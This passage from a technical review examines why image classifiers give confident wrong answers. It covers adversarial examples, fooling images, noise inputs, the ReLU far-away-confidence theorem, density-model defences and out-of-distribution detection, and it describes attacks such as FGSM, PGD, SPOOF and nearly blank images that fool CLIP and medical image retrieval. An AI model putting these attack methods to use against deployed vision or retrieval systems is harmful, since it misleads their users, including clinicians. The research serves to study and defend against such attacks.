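where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the largest perturbation that a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows. The toy model gives the direction of the effect without showing that class regions come within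 reach of an attack.

The team then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, and these regions were further from random noise. Even the most robust network had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few cases where the ratio was lower, such as 80 for deer in one of the most robust networks, the samples began to look like the animal instead of noise. For the truck class, distances from real photographs closely tracked distances from noise.

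This correlation does not show that large regions cause vulnerability. Adversarial training makes a network's outputs change more slowly as the image changes. That alone would make the network more robust, and it would also make the samples move further from the initial noise, which would tend to lower their participation ratio. The fixed 90% confidence threshold also skews the comparison, because it selects a more extreme part of a robust network's regions than of a standard network's. Robust networks give correctly classified test images only 60% to 70% confidence on average, while a standard network is often at least 95% confident.

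Vulnerability to adversarial examples and high confidence on noise also do not imply each other. An attack only needs to make the wrong class the most probable one, not to give it 90% confidence. For example, FGSM often fooled the RBF network of 2014 without making it confident. Robust accuracy depends only on inputs very close to real images, so a network could in principle be robust and still be confident about noise elsewhere.

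On this account, a perturbed image lies in a part of its new class's region that real members of that class almost never occupy. It should therefore be unlike the training data for the new class, even though it remains very close to a real image of its original class.

### Which accounts compete with the linear explanation

Superposition is compatible with the linear explanation and makes it more specific. Stevinson and colleagues argue that linearity lets gradient attacks work, while the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive. Their network with $m = k$ was just as linear as the compressed ones but had no adversarial examples, which supports Tanay and Griffin's argument that linearity isn't enough to cause them.

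The non-robust features account is compatible with the 2014 mechanism but gives a different cause. The rule $u + 250v$ is linear, and a single gradient step is enough to make it misclassify an input. Its weights differ from those of a person's rule because of the data, a difference the linear argument left unexplained. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hoped that less linear models would solve the problem, but if non-robust patterns help with classification, training any model only for accuracy favors their use. Nakkiran's bugs fit the linear explanation worst. They don't transfer, and Crawford and colleagues found that they lie in sharply curved parts of the loss surface, much like the isolated pockets in the explanation that the linear one was meant to replace.

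Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli's measurements fit both the linear explanation and the alternative they propose, that class regions are too large. A class score that keeps rising almost linearly as the input moves along the score's gradient would itself produce a huge region of inputs that the network classifies confidently. Distinguishing the two explanations would require shrinking the regions directly, without adversarial training, and testing whether the network became robust, but none of the 18 networks was trained that way.

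## Confident predictions far from the training data

The linear explanation was meant to account for the effect of small changes, but it also predicts errors on inputs unlike the training data. If class scores keep rising almost linearly far from the data, confidence rises too, even though no training images there justify it. Adversarial examples and false confidence on OOD inputs would then share a cause.

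### Random noise

An appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tests this prediction on rubbish inputs, which a person would not place in any class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy generated 10,000 noise images by drawing each pixel from a standard normal distribution, and gave them to several MNIST classifiers. They gave 1,000 similar images to a CIFAR-10 network. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

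| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maxout network with softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, maxout network with independent sigmoid outputs | 68% | 87.9% |
| MNIST, softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| MNIST, RBF network | 0% | no errors |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The RBF network fits the linear explanation, because its response fades with distance. Replacing the softmax with independent sigmoids, which can all be close to zero, lowered the error rate by about 30 percentage points, but most of the errors remained. Softmax regression is the most linear model in the table, yet it made fewer errors than either maxout network, so the steepness of the scores must matter as well as their linearity.

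The MNIST noise is an extreme test because about two thirds of its values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and its Euclidean norm is about three times that of a typical digit.

The errors were also concentrated in a few classes. The maxout network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. To produce a rubbish input of a chosen class $i$, the paper adds one gradient step to a noise image:

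$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\nabla_x\, p(y=i \mid x)$$

On CIFAR-10, one step succeeded 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. One step always made the network classify noise as a truck, which it never did with plain noise. Airplanes were the hardest class, with a success rate of 24.7%, so an attacker who draws fresh noise after each failure needs about four attempts on average.

Training a maxout network on Gaussian noise eliminated its errors on such noise without harming its accuracy on digits. But changing a noise image by one FGSM step was enough to cause errors again.

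### Evolved fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) drew attention to rubbish inputs in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which called them "fooling images". Their evolutionary algorithm stored the image that had received the classifier's highest confidence so far for each class. It repeatedly mutated one of these images. If the classifier gave the mutant a higher confidence for any class, the mutant replaced that class's stored image. One version mutated the pixels directly. The other mutated a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

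On MNIST, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. On AlexNet, the patterned images reached a median of 88.11% over the thousand ImageNet classes, but the directly mutated ones reached only 21.59%. Many of the patterned images contain a typical feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball.

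Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy objected that evolution was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the patterns came from the search method. Unstructured images can fool AlexNet too, if the search is long enough. With 8,000 queries per class, directly mutated images reached a median confidence of only 25.89%, which seemed to count against the objection. When Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment in *SPOOF* with 50,000 queries per class, the median rose to 99.91%.

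Nguyen and colleagues, and later Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, suspected that classifiers assign each class too large a region of input space. On this view, a fooling image gets high confidence because it lies deep inside such a region, far from any decision boundary, whereas an adversarial example lies just across a boundary from a real image.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining with an extra class for fooling images. On ImageNet, this cut the median confidence of new patterned images from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, new images still reached 99.99% confidence after fifteen rounds of retraining, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. The ImageNet network may mostly have learned to recognise the generator's style. People had used the same kind of generator to breed 70 pictures that they recognised as objects, and the network put 45 of these into the fooling class.

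### The theorem for ReLU classifiers

A large family of neural networks provably becomes more confident far from the training data. The simplest case is a ReLU classifier with two classes and no biases, the constants usually added to each weighted sum. Multiplying the input by 5 multiplies every weighted sum by 5, and ReLUs preserve this factor, so both logits also grow fivefold. If the logits originally differed by 2, the difference grows to 10 and the confidence rises from 88% to 99.995%, although the scaling adds no evidence about what the input shows.

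Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the general result. The regions in which a ReLU network is exactly linear are convex, and there are only finitely many of them. Take an input $x$ and follow the ray $\alpha x$ outwards as $\alpha$ grows. A straight line that leaves a convex region can never return to it, so the ray must eventually enter a last region and stay there. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

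$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the gradient of that logit in the last region and $a_k$ is a constant. The class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Its softmax probability therefore approaches 1.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, average or max pooling, and a linear output layer. It requires that no two classes have the same gradient in any region, and such a match would be very unusual in a trained network. It holds for every direction $x$ except those in which two classes tie for the largest $v_k\cdot x$, and a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of them.

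Hein and colleagues also proved that RBF networks, by contrast, give all $K$ classes probabilities arbitrarily close to $1/K$ when the input is far enough from every stored centre.

Some OOD detectors divide the logits by a constant, but this only means that an input has to be further from the training data to get the same confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that operates on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. This is true of techniques that treat high confidence as a sign of a normal input, but a detector could still flag extremely large logits.

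The theorem does not apply to some architectures. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded, because it rescales the activations of each input to a fixed mean and variance. Batch normalisation does not, because at test time it rescales every input by the same averages from training, which is a linear step. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a class. They proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in such a network bounds the expected output for every input. Without one, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit.

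A bound on the scores doesn't guarantee low confidence, however. If the logit gap can never exceed 10, the confidence can still reach 99.995%.

### What survives inside the pixel range

Real images can't be scaled up indefinitely, since their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A uniformly grey image with values of 0.5 can only double before it is completely white. In the two-class example, doubling raises the gap from 2 to 4 and the confidence to 98%. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks are overconfident on valid images far from the training data.

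Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on SVHN. They then clipped the values back into the valid range, and on each dataset the network was still more than 95% confident for over 98% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to 1, so these CIFAR-10 images are mostly white with scattered darker values. The results are good evidence of overconfidence inside the valid pixel range, but weaker evidence that linear growth of the logits causes it, because a clipped image is no longer a scaled copy of the original noise.

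Unoptimised noise is less of a problem on some datasets. On blurred noise, the MNIST network's average confidence was only 46%, and ranking by confidence separated noise from digits almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 83% and an AUROC of 0.83. But when PGD could change each value of the noise by up to 0.3, the average confidence rose to 100% on all four datasets tested, and the AUROC fell below 0.04. A network can therefore have low confidence on a sample of noise images but high confidence on other noise images close to them.

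### Repairs that lower confidence far away

Hein and colleagues proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), a form of adversarial training on noise. At each step, PGD searches near a noise image for the input that gets the most confident prediction, and training then lowers that confidence. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average confidence on attacked noise from 100% to 11%, close to the ideal 10%, without increasing the test error. But the network still had ReLU units, so the theorem applied. Scaling uniform noise by a median factor of 45 brought the confidence back to 99.9%.

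A more thorough repair is to model where the data lie, as Nguyen and colleagues had suggested in 2014, when generative models could not yet cope with ImageNet. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combined a classifier's probability $p_f(y\mid x)$ with two estimated densities, $q_{\text{in}}$ for the training distribution and $q_{\text{out}}$ for everything else. If both sources are equally likely in advance, the combined probability of class $y$ is

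$$\hat p(y\mid x) = \frac{p_f(y\mid x)\,q_{\text{in}}(x) + \tfrac1K\,q_{\text{out}}(x)}{q_{\text{in}}(x) + q_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Suppose the two-class network is 99.995% confident. The combined confidence is 99.5% if $q_{\text{in}}$ is a hundred times $q_{\text{out}}$, and 50.5% if $q_{\text{in}}$ is a hundredth of $q_{\text{out}}$. The repair never changes the ranking of the classes, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

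Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussian curves. The method keeps every curve in $q_{\text{out}}$ at least twice as wide as any curve in $q_{\text{in}}$. Wider curves fall off more slowly, so $q_{\text{out}}$ dominates far from the data and the combined probabilities approach $1/K$, whatever the classifier's logits are. Meinke and Hein chose this simple model because they could prove how it behaves far from the data. More powerful generative models offer no such control, and earlier work had found that some of them assign high likelihoods to data unlike their training data.

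The same formula gives an upper limit on confidence throughout a ball around any point. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each in which their CIFAR-10 model's confidence provably stays below 11%. They then used PGD to search the same balls for confident predictions by their model and by others. One of the others used outlier exposure, which trains a network to give every class the same probability on a large collection of unrelated pictures but has no density model. The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from three kinds of OOD input.

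| Method | Attacked noise | SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.000 | 0.958 | 0.873 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.000 | 0.988 | 0.953 |
| ACET | 0.999 | 0.937 | 0.869 |
| Density model | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.942 |

The density model was certain to do best in the first column, because that test used only balls covered by its proven guarantee. Outlier exposure did slightly better in the other two columns. The density model was also trained on unrelated pictures, which probably account for most of its success on real OOD images, while the densities provide the guarantee.

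Rashid and colleagues object that modelling the data is harder than classifying them. They instead add an extra class whose logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features in the network's last hidden layer. If the features grow in proportion to distance, this logit grows with the square of the distance and overtakes all the others. On CIFAR-10, they tested noise scaled by a factor of 10,000. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, an ordinary network accepted all of this noise and theirs accepted none. On more realistic OOD sets, the repair for far-away inputs again brought no clear gain. Their network accepted an average of 6.0% of these inputs, compared with 5.7% for an extra class without the squared features.

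Another approach averages predictions over many plausible sets of weights. According to *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), doing this for the last layer is enough. However, the uncertainty then grows only as fast as the score. As *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) explains, confidence in a two-class problem therefore levels off at a value below 1 that may still be well above one half.

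### Nearly blank images and newer vision models

SPOOF, an attack Gupta and colleagues described in 2025, starts from a black image. It repeatedly sets one randomly chosen colour value to a random number and keeps the change if the model gives the target class a higher probability. It needs neither gradients nor an evolutionary algorithm. Gupta and colleagues allowed 50,000 attempts for each of the thousand ImageNet classes.

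| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Median share of values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 3.6% |

The gap between median and mean shows that some classes were harder to target on the two convolutional networks. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer and the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool. It uses layer normalisation, so its scores can't grow without limit, and SPOOF images never leave the pixel range. The ReLU theorem therefore can't explain the result, though the part of the linear argument about many small contributions might. For ResNet-50, the search changed about 1,900 values (1.3%) and kept each change because it raised the target's probability. But Gupta and colleagues didn't measure whether the networks responded linearly to these changes.

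They also retrained each network with an added class for fooling images. SPOOF still reached median confidences of 97% or more when given three times as many attempts. This was a limited test of retraining because they updated only the final layer.

In October 2026, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues applied the same kind of search to models that have no fixed list of classes, in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*. CLIP converts images and captions into vectors, and a search engine can rank images by the cosine of the angle between the two. Starting from a white image and changing about 0.3% of its values, the search produced images with an average cosine of 0.33 to the caption of their target class, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of that class. For 94.1% of the images produced, the target caption was the closest of a thousand captions. Changing the same number of values at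 random had almost no effect. The search also succeeded 85.8% of the time on DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions. Both encoders scale every vector to length 1 and a cosine can't exceed 1, so unlimited growth can't explain these results either.

When Gupta and colleagues blended one of these images into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering. They conclude that the nearly blank images occupy isolated pockets, which would fit the older pocket explanation better than the linear one. But a drop along the line between two images doesn't show that a region is isolated in every direction.

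The attack can make a search return a nearly blank image instead of a real one. The team added a thousand nearly blank images, one per class, to 1.28 million real ones, and the intended blank image came first for 32.1% of the caption searches. With BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, nearly blank images matched a radiology report better than the patient's own chest X-ray in 91.2% of pairs from one collection and 55.2% from another. In one case, the team passed the top result to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Its output correctly described the picture as black, with no diagnostic content, but the model had no X-ray to examine. The images rarely worked on a different encoder, and compression, cropping, blurring or resizing easily disrupted them.

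### Why a common cause may need two remedies

A classifier should have low confidence in every class when given a rubbish input, which is far from the data and depicts nothing. An adversarial example made from a photo of a cat is close to a real image and still shows a cat, so the classifier should answer "cat". Lowering confidence with distance from the data can fix overconfidence on rubbish inputs without making the classifier's answers more stable near real images, as was the case with the RBF network of 2014.

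ACET only partly helps a network detect adversarial examples, which its training does not include; it trains on attacked noise instead. Hein and colleagues made adversarial examples from test images and measured how well low confidence distinguished them from clean ones. ACET raised the AUROC from 0.004 to 0.78 on SVHN, but only from 0.03 to 0.51 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is no better than chance, even though the same network detected attacked noise almost perfectly.

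## Whether adversarial examples are out of distribution

If adversarial examples are out of distribution, a good OOD detector should catch them too, and one method could handle both kinds of input. Whether they are OOD depends on what one means by "out of distribution", and calling them covariate shift, as Karunanayake and colleagues do, doesn't settle the question.

### Five meanings of "out of distribution"

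Take a photograph of a cat that an attacker has slightly perturbed so that a network classifies it as a dog.

| Meaning | The perturbed cat |
|---|---|
| Outside the support: the natural source can never produce it | Hard to establish for photographs, because camera noise could in principle produce almost any faint pattern |
| In a region of low density: the source rarely produces anything like it | Usually less probable than the clean photograph, according to density models |
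| Off the data manifold | Usually yes, but by no more than the length of the perturbation if the clean photograph was on it |
| Atypical in feature space: the network's internal activations are unusual | Depends on the attack and the layer, since the activations may resemble a dog's |
| Of a new class | No, it is still a cat |

The support of the data distribution is easier to judge for handwritten digits, where some background pixels are always black. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) point out in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that an attack that brightens one of these pixels produces an image with zero probability.

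An input can have low density without being out of distribution. A photograph of a hairless cat may be very improbable and still come from the same source as the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish outliers from OOD inputs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Density also depends on how images are encoded. Storing brightness on a different scale changes the density of every picture and can change which of two pictures has the higher density.

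### An argument in four steps

The usual case for calling adversarial examples OOD goes like this:

1. Natural images fill only a thin region of input space.
2. An adversarial perturbation moves an image out of that region.
3. The network makes an error because the image has left the region.
4. A detector can measure that the image has left.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. If perturbed images leave the region but no detector can measure this, they are OOD in a way that doesn't help a defender. If leaving the region doesn't cause the error, a detector could still work as long as attacks move images out of the region as a side effect.

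### How thin the region is

Photographs of one class vary mostly in a few directions, about 10 to 20 out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 according to the measurements in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The region they occupy could still be thicker than an adversarial perturbation is long, because small variations in the other directions add up. If photographs had a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each of the remaining 3,050 or so directions, these variations would have a typical combined Euclidean length of 0.55, which is longer than many successful adversarial perturbations.

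Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds it. The CIFAR-10 version used a code of 128 numbers. The average distance between the original and rebuilt images was 7.9, while a typical attack moved an image by only 0.3. The mean squared error they report implies a smaller distance of roughly 0.5, but that is still larger than the attack's. Clean photographs were so far from this approximate manifold that the distance exceeded the size of the attacks. A better autoencoder might reduce this distance, so the result doesn't show how thick the true region is. It does mean that the evidence for a thin region is much better at the scale of whole photographs than at the scale of perturbations.

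### Whether perturbations leave it

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. A program generates its images by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They attacked a classifier with PGD at a max-norm budget of 0.3, then searched for the closest image that the program could make of the same letter in the same typeface. This was almost always the original test image, so the perturbations had moved the images off the manifold in a nearly perpendicular direction.

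They also give a reason to expect this. If training has made the loss almost zero everywhere on the manifold around an image, moving along the manifold doesn't change the loss. The gradient must then be perpendicular to the manifold, and a gradient attack will leave it.

However, almost any perturbation would leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. The program has six continuous controls for each letter and typeface, so the manifold has at most six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. Less than 1% of a random perturbation's squared length would lie along the manifold.

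Shamir and colleagues compared attacks with random directions. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its projection onto the manifold, so a high ratio means the perturbation is mostly perpendicular to the manifold. For a random direction, the ratio is about $\sqrt{n/k}$, where $n$ is the number of values in the image and $k$ is the dimension of the manifold. They also ran PGD with every step confined to the manifold.

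| Dataset | $k$ and $n$ | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for PGD | Extra distance needed when confined to the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 and 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 (two classes) | 128 and 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet (two classes) | 3,584 and 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

The attacks were mostly perpendicular to the manifold, but they were more perpendicular than random noise only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they were considerably more aligned with the manifold than random noise would be.

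The last two columns nearly agree, as they should if the networks are close to linear at these distances. A linear network's nearest adversarial example lies along its gradient. An attack confined to the manifold can use only the gradient's projection onto it, so it must move farther by exactly the ratio in the fourth column. The extra distance is therefore further evidence that the networks are locally linear, but it adds little to what the ratio already showed about manifolds.

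The best-known early evidence on density comes from *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017), which trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. A PixelCNN is a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities to get the image's likelihood. Attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 systematically lowered this likelihood, even though the PixelCNN was trained without any information about the attacks or the classifier.

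To turn the likelihood into a test of a single image $x$, they ranked it among the $N$ training images:

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

where $T$ is the number of training images that are no more likely than $x$. If 499 of the 50,000 training images are as improbable as $x$, then $p$ is 1%. Clean test images had nearly uniform $p$-values, as they should. The values for FGSM and its many-step version were far from uniform. The deviation was smaller, though still considerable, for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that succeeds.

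### Whether leaving the region causes the error

In Shamir and colleagues' dimpled manifold model, a small step away from the natural images can change a network's classification. Natural images can be pictured as points on a flat sheet in a room. Training first pulls the decision boundary down until it lies almost flat along the sheet, rather than upright between the cats and the dogs. It then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that it passes just below the cats and just above the dogs. If the boundary is 0.05 below a cat, lowering the image by 0.06 changes the classification to dog, even if the nearest dog on the sheet is a whole unit away.

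According to the model, networks learn such boundaries because a steep response perpendicular to the sheet lets them separate neighbouring images with only gentle bends in the boundary, and nothing in the training data penalises that steepness. The model also explains why perturbations look like noise instead of the target class, since an attack moves the image off the sheet rather than towards images of that class. Under this model, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

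The clearest support for Shamir and colleagues' model comes from toy problems in two and three dimensions, where plots show a small network's decision boundary moving toward the data and then bending around the labeled points. On CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50. This distance fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, which is consistent with their model but also with a tilting boundary, as in Tanay and Griffin's account. The model doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which Shamir and colleagues call the main open problem.

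The manifold model has been described as compatible with non-robust features, which would correspond to directions off the manifold. But those features help to classify clean photographs, so clean photographs must vary at least slightly in those directions, and the manifold can't be perfectly flat.

PixelDefend tests the causal claim more directly, by moving images back towards the training distribution. It replaces each value in the image, one at a time, with the value within 16 steps of the original to which the PixelCNN assigns the highest probability. The table gives a CIFAR-10 ResNet's accuracy under perturbations of at most 8 steps. Feature squeezing, an older defence, reduces the number of colours and applies a smoothing filter, without using a density model.

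| Input | No defence | Feature squeezing | PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 84% | 85% |
| Random noise | 87% | 82% | 83% |
| FGSM | 15% | 20% | 46% |
| Many-step FGSM | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 75% | 80% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 78% | 78% |

Making the adversarial images more probable restored many correct classifications, which supports the idea that their low probability helps cause the errors. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, though, plain smoothing worked about as well, so these perturbations may simply be fragile.

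Random noise also clearly lowered the likelihood of the images, yet the network still classified 87% of them correctly. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed the $p$-values less than noise did but reduced accuracy to zero. Low density alone therefore can't explain the errors. The direction in which an image leaves the high-density region matters far more than whether it leaves.

The classifier can also misclassify purified images, even though the PixelCNN has already moved them towards higher density. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the purifier and the classifier together and reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%.

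### Errors that stay inside the distribution

Stutz and colleagues looked for adversarial examples on the data manifold. They changed the inputs of a generator, such as the rotation of a letter in FONTS, rather than changing pixels directly, and used gradients to find inputs that fooled the classifier. For datasets whose manifold was unknown, they trained a separate generator for each class. Their definition requires the true class to stay the same, so rotating a letter until it becomes another letter doesn't count.

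On-manifold adversarial examples exist, although they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, the attack made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8. The on-manifold examples behaved like test errors. As the training set grew from 250 images to 40,000, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed.

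On-manifold adversarial examples refute the claim that a network errs only on inputs off the manifold. But more training data made them rarer without doing the same for ordinary adversarial examples, which supports the narrower claim that the two are different kinds of error. The on-manifold attack limits how much the generator's inputs can change, not how much the pixels can, so the resulting images may exceed the small pixel change that most other work allows in an adversarial example.

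Results on photographs are always open to the objection that the manifold or the density model was wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided this objection by using synthetic data whose true distribution is given by a formula. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions, on a sphere of radius 1 for one class and a sphere of radius 1.3 for the other. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

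They then attacked it with PGD, moving each point back onto its own sphere after every step. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. All points on a sphere have the same density, so these adversarial examples are inside the support, on the manifold and as probable as any normal input. The claim that adversarial perturbations must leave the natural region is therefore false in this problem.

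A simpler network shows how such errors can be both very rare and close to everything. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 = 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, but most of its $\alpha_i$ were outside this range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the wrong values average out. An attacker can shift the point's length onto the axes where $\alpha_i$ is too large.

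Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, for any classifier with error rate $\mu$ on these spheres, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most roughly $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt n$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1% and $n = 500$, this is $2.33/22.4$, or about 0.10. They conclude that adversarial examples on the spheres are ordinary errors, with no characteristic that could reveal tampering.

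There are good reasons not to extend this conclusion to photographs. A step of 0.18 is 18% of the input's length, about three times the relative size of a typical 8/255 perturbation. Real networks are also more fragile than the geometry requires. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and is on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at a distance of only 1.3.

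Even on the spheres, the errors are avoidable. With unlimited training data, the ellipsoid network learned a correct value for every $\alpha_i$. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that is almost perfect even under attack. It uses the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius $r$ are nearly always about $r\sqrt2$ apart.

### Whether a detector can measure the departure

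A researcher can show that a perturbed image has left the manifold more easily than a deployed detector can, because the detector doesn't have the clean original. For real images, Stutz and colleagues estimate the distance from the manifold using both the perturbed image and the original, and they note that this estimate can't be used for detection.

A density model can score an input without the original image, but high density doesn't guarantee that the input is normal. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN house numbers 2.39, where a lower number means a more probable image. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical house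 number about $2^{3300}$ times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

They found the same failure with variational autoencoders and with PixelCNN, the type of model that PixelDefend uses. The failure did not occur in reverse, since a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. They attribute the gap partly to the averages and variances of the two datasets.

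Even in a simple distribution, the point of highest density can be unlike a typical sample. For example, if each sample consists of 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where every number is zero, but the Euclidean norm of a sample is almost always close to 55.

These results cast doubt on the idea that a density threshold measures whether an input is OOD. A PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 tends to flag a perturbed image of a cat and accept an image of a house number. Perhaps this is because faint noise makes pixels hard to predict from their neighbours, while the pixels in a smooth picture of a digit are easy to predict. Song and colleagues observed that PixelCNN detects changes that lower an image's probability much more readily than changes that raise it.

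The most recent evidence concerns features instead of pixels. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors, or embeddings, that CLIP and similar models produce for images and text. They argue that clean embeddings vary mainly in a few directions and that attacks push embeddings out of the region the clean ones occupy. If so, a perturbed image's embedding should be further from randomly chosen clean embeddings than a clean image's embedding is.

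Measurements of attacks on CLIP's image encoder strongly support the claim that adversarial examples are out of distribution. An embedding's average distance to its ten nearest clean embeddings separated attacked from clean ImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.997. Attacked embeddings also had larger components in directions where clean embeddings vary little. But the two distributions differed most along the leading directions, where clean embeddings vary a lot, so movement off the manifold is only part of the change.

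The effect is also less general than the theory suggests. ALBEF and TCL combine an image embedding and a text embedding in a further encoder. When the attack targeted the combined embedding, the nearest-neighbour score on ALBEF fell to an AUROC of 0.52 for ImageNet pictures. On TCL, it was 0.33 in a test of matching pictures to captions, which means attacked images were usually closer to their clean neighbours than clean images were. The score uses the image encoder's output, and this attack could succeed without moving that output away from those of clean images. Other geometric scores did better, reaching 0.81 on ALBEF.

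The mathematical argument has a gap as well. It models the embedding $z$ after an attack as

$$z' = \lambda(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} z, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of clean embeddings. This formula shrinks $z$ along every principal direction. If the embeddings are centred on zero, shrinking brings the attacked one closer to a random clean one on average, the opposite of the theorem's conclusion. CLIP's embeddings lie in a narrow cone away from zero, which might rescue the result, but then it depends on where the embeddings are centred and not just on their uneven spread. The measurements are better evidence than the proof. They also depend on what the attacker wants: on CLIP, the nearest-neighbour AUROC for one set of captioned photographs fell from 1.00 to 0.68 when the attack also tried to keep the distance small.

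### What detection scores measure

Li and colleagues make a more basic objection, which also applies to ordinary OOD inputs. They argue that scores based on features or logits don't measure whether an input came from a different source. Feature-based scores measure whether the input's activations are far from those of the training data, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose.

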